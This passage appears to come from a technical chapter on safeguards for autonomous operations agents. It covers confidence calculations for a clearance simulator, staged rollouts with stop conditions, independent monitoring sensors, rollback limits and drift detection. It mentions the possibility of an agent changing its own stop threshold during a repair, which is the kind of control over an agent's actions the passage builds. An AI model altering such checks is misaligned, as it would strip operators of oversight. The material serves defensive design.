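The last column of the table shows how many simulator passes would have to prove correct in the live system, with no failures, to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is low enough. The calculation assumes the trials are independent.

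| Action | Expected harm | Highest tolerable risk | Passes needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, rollback always works | $1,000 | 5% | 59 |
| Repair, rollback works 95% of the time | $5,950 | 0.84% | About 355 |
| Repair, rollback works half the time | $50,500 | 0.10% | About 3,000 |
| Repair, no rollback | $100,000 | 0.05% | About 6,000 |
| Deleting the only copy of a $5 million database | $5,000,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

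A simulator with a false clearance risk of 1% is good enough to act on only in the first row. Most of the expected harm in the second row comes from the 5% of cases in which rollback fails, so making automatic action acceptable may take less work by testing the rollback than by improving the simulator. Running 300,000 trials to justify a deletion is impractical, so a person should review it.

If the reviewer catches only half of the false clearances, a review is worth half as much and the tolerable risk doubles. When the stakes are high, the operator should get a better review or not carry out the action, rather than accept the higher risk.

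### Limiting the harm after a false clearance

Even a well-measured check will sometimes pass a bad action, but carrying out the action in stages can limit the damage. In the two-link example, the remaining link is at 50% of capacity before the repair, and the simulator predicts that moving all the other link's traffic onto it will add 32 percentage points. The operator can move a quarter of that traffic first, for a predicted load of 58%. If the real load is 62%, the increase is 12 points instead of 8, and moving all the traffic would bring the link to about 98%.

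A stop condition should compare the outcome with the prediction. Here the operator should stop if the first stage takes the load above about 61%, because at that rate of increase the full move would exceed the 95% limit. A condition that checked only the limit would not have triggered yet, since a load of 62% is itself safe. The agent shouldn't be able to change the 61% threshold once the repair has begun.

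Staging helps even more when an action affects many devices. Suppose a faulty configuration goes first to 10 routers, then to 100 in total and finally to all 1,000, and monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting the fault at each of the first two stages. If those chances are independent, the average number of affected routers is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 28

If monitoring that misses the fault at the first stage always misses it at the second too, perhaps because it measures the wrong quantity, the average is 109, still far below 1,000. But a fault that appears only when most of the routers have the new configuration will pass both early stages unnoticed.

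Monitoring also needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the agent's or the simulator's view of the system. Zhan and colleagues contrast a smart lock with a heater on a smart plug. The lock checks its own bolt and can relock itself after 30 seconds, but the plug's reported state may be the only evidence that the heater is off. A separate temperature or power sensor would show whether the heater had really stopped.

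Rollback has its own weaknesses. The command may not be able to reach the equipment if the action has cut the network connection, as Facebook's maintenance command did in 2021. An action can also become impossible to undo partway through. The operator can restore the traffic within seconds while the second link is idle, but not once a technician has opened the cable. The agent should therefore repeat the check with fresh data just before that point.

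Alibaba's engineers use several of these measures, including rollback and daily comparisons of simulated with measured loads, but the company's incident figures can't show how much each contributed.

Comparisons of this kind also show when a calibration no longer holds. The 9-point band should cover the real peak in 95% of repairs. If it still does, 4 or more of the next 20 repairs would exceed it only 1.6% of the time, so the operator should suspend automatic clearance if that happens. Engineers then need to find the cause before they refit anything, since the fault may lie in the monitoring data. They can also act before errors accumulate. NASA tells developers to state in advance which changes to the real system would make a model obsolete, and a firmware update on the routers could be one of them.

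### Effects that are permanent or late

All of these measures assume that somebody notices a problem while there is still time to act. An agent can't recall an email once the recipient has read it. A robot arm may hit a person before any monitor reacts. People may not notice that log files are missing until an audit months later, and by then a staged rollout with a day between stages would have deleted all of them.

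Sometimes an operator can make a permanent action reversible for a while. A mail server can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a storage system can move files to a hidden folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. The delay helps only if something is likely to reveal a mistake before it ends. Thirty days is enough if an employee uses the files every week, but not if only a yearly audit would show that they are missing.

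Late effects also delay drift detection. If the outcome of a repair is known the next morning, the operator learns within weeks that the simulator is getting worse. If the outcome takes a year, the agent may carry out a thousand more actions before the first failure appears in the record. For actions with such late outcomes, the operator has to set the tolerable risk as if rollback did not exist, which lowers it from 5% to 0.05% in the repair example.
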